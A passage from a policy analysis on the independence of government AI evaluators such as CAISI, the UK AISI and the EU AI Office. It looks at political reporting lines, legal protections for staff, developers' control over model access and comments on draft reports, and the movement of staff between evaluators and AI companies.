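ABC News reported in November that CAISI has an informal reporting line to the White House. This is harder to audit than a formal one because no published document sets out who can ask for what. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Some White House offices are also exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so an auditor should ask the Commerce Department for copies of its correspondence with the White House.

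Critics fear that officials could alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that being closer to the president could bring the center more attention and perhaps more money. CAISI has little of either, and OpenAI has urged policymakers to increase the center's $10 million budget. When the White House launched a program in July to coordinate the repair of software flaws, it did not list CAISI among the agencies involved, according to Сизов. Independent findings are of little use if nobody in government reads them, but the White House could receive each one on the day CAISI finishes it without having any say over the text. That would give the center influence with much less risk of political interference.

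### Exposure is not alteration

An auditor should sort this evidence by what it can prove. The short-lived directors, the informal reporting line and the small budget show that CAISI is exposed to pressure, but not that anyone applied any. The reported order to stop publishing is stronger evidence, because it suggests that officials outside the center decided what the public could read. It doesn't show that they altered any findings.

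To show that somebody altered a finding, an auditor would need something like two drafts with different conclusions and no new data or scientific argument to explain the change. No such drafts from CAISI are public, but CAISI doesn't publish its drafts, so this is only weak evidence that none exist.

An auditor who can't get drafts can check whom the evaluator's questionable choices favour. Some of CAISI's choices suit the government. Its estimate of DeepSeek's lag was near the top of the plausible range, and its recent reports on individual models all cover Chinese ones. But CAISI also gave GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, a prompt that improved its maths scores, and its instruction to study Chinese models was public, in the president's AI Action Plan. This pattern justifies asking for the drafts, but it doesn't show that anyone changed a result.

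### Legal protections

| | Legal basis | Fixed term for its head | Duty to publish its findings | Protection for staff who object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | A decision by ministers | No | No | Civil Service Code and general whistleblowing law |
| EU AI Office | A Commission decision, with powers from the AI Act | No | No general duty | EU staff rules on reporting wrongdoing |
| CAISI | A decision by the commerce secretary | No | No | Federal whistleblower law and the Commerce order |

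The EU's arrangement is formally the strongest, because the AI Office's powers to test models come from a law that no single minister can repeal. But the Office is part of the Commission, which also wants Europe to build more AI. The experts on the Office's scientific panel are better protected than its staff. They serve renewable two-year terms, and the AI Act forbids them to take instructions from anyone.

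In Britain, AISI's staff can complain to the independent Civil Service Commission if someone asks them to act dishonestly or without objectivity. Official statistics have much better protection. The UK Statistics Authority exists by statute and answers to Parliament, and ministers can normally see figures no more than 24 hours before publication. The government could now adopt a similar limit on early access to AISI's reports, with exceptions for findings that would help attackers.

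Since 2012, American whistleblower law has protected federal employees, including those at CAISI, who reveal censorship of research or technical information if they reasonably believe that the censorship breaks the law, abuses authority or seriously endangers the public. Staff may disclose classified material only to authorized recipients, such as an inspector general, and not to journalists.

Of the bills introduced in the current Congress, Representative Paul Tonko's Scientific Integrity Act deals most directly with pressure. It would forbid officials to suppress findings, delay them without a scientific reason, or retaliate against scientists. It would also require each agency's integrity officer to be a career employee, whereas the 2025 order puts a political appointee in charge of complaints. Another bill, by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would make developers take part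 in a testing programme at the Energy Department. The evaluator would then depend less on the companies but would still be under a cabinet secretary. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that Congress should consider an independent testing authority, which only Congress can create and fund.

Fixed terms protect directors from political pressure less than they seem to. In August 2025, President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labor statistics, in the second year of her four-year term, hours after her bureau published weak employment figures. A fixed term still makes a dismissal easy to notice, whereas few people notice when an acting director leaves.

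The EPA provides a recent test of internal rules. In July 2025, it announced that it would close its research office, which had assessed the dangers of chemicals separately from the officials who write regulations. The EPA argued that the reorganization would save money and tie science more closely to the agency's legal duties. The new research unit is in the Administrator's office. *EPA’s research efforts are swayed by administration priorities, official says* (Graham, 2026) describes the old office as formerly independent.

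STM's *Agencies start to release ‘Gold Standard Science’ approaches* reports that the EPA still had a scientific-integrity policy, having returned to its 2012 version under the presidential order. Such a policy can forbid a manager to change a study's conclusion, but it can't keep the office that does the studies open or make its replacement choose the same subjects. CAISI is at least as easy to reorganize, since the commerce secretary gave it its present form by announcing the change.

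### Depending on the companies

Because access to unreleased models is voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can send its next model late or not at all, without making a threat. An auditor could check whether this pressure affects the evaluator's reports by comparing those on models from cooperating companies with those on open-weight models, which the evaluator can test without permission. If the evaluator describes similar scores more gently when it needs the developer's help, it should have to explain why.

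In June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign users' access to its two newest models. According to the Brennan Center, the department apparently acted after another company warned it of a way around the models' safeguards. The warning may have been justified, but a company can gain from raising an alarm about a competitor's models. The evaluator should therefore record who suggested each test.

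Lobbying can also shorten the time available for testing. An earlier draft of the president's June order gave the government 90 days with a new model, and the final version allows at most 30. The Brennan Center cites media reports that the investor David Sacks, who had left the White House in March, helped persuade the president to hold back the order and dropped his opposition after the period was shortened. There was a public-interest argument for the change, since long reviews also delay useful products. But an evaluator with 30 days may have to skip slow tests, such as uplift studies, that could have produced unwelcome findings.

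Developers also control which version of a model the evaluator gets and what it can see. For example, AISI could not check GPT-5.5's final safeguards or read GPT-5's reasoning, though neither case suggests bad faith. Each report should list what the evaluator asked for, what it received and when, so readers can see whether one company refuses more often than others.

Letting a company comment on a draft is reasonable, because its engineers may spot a mistake or a detail that would help attackers. But outsiders can't tell which comments changed the text. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, addresses this by printing an agency's comments and its own response to them in the final report. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General did much the same with Walsh's rebuttal. AI evaluators could also publish companies' comments and their own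 responses, after removing sensitive details.

Staff move between government evaluators and AI companies in both directions. Paul Christiano, who led AI safety work at the American institute, had worked at OpenAI, and AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. An evaluator that refused to hire from the companies would do worse work. Hopes of a future job at a company are harder to manage than old loyalties, because nobody has to declare them. A waiting period before staff join a company they have tested would help, and so would a public list of who stayed out of each evaluation.

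The companies and the evaluators have disclosed little about their agreements. Britain published memorandums with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. They are not legally binding, and they cover both cooperation with AISI and plans to use the companies' products in public services. The department that oversees AISI therefore also promotes the companies AISI tests. In August 2024, NIST announced that its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release, but it did not publish the agreements.

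An auditor should ask for the clauses in the evaluator's contract with the AI company that cover how long testing lasts, which versions the evaluator gets, who may comment on drafts, and whether the company can block publication. Releasing those clauses would reveal nothing about how to misuse a model.
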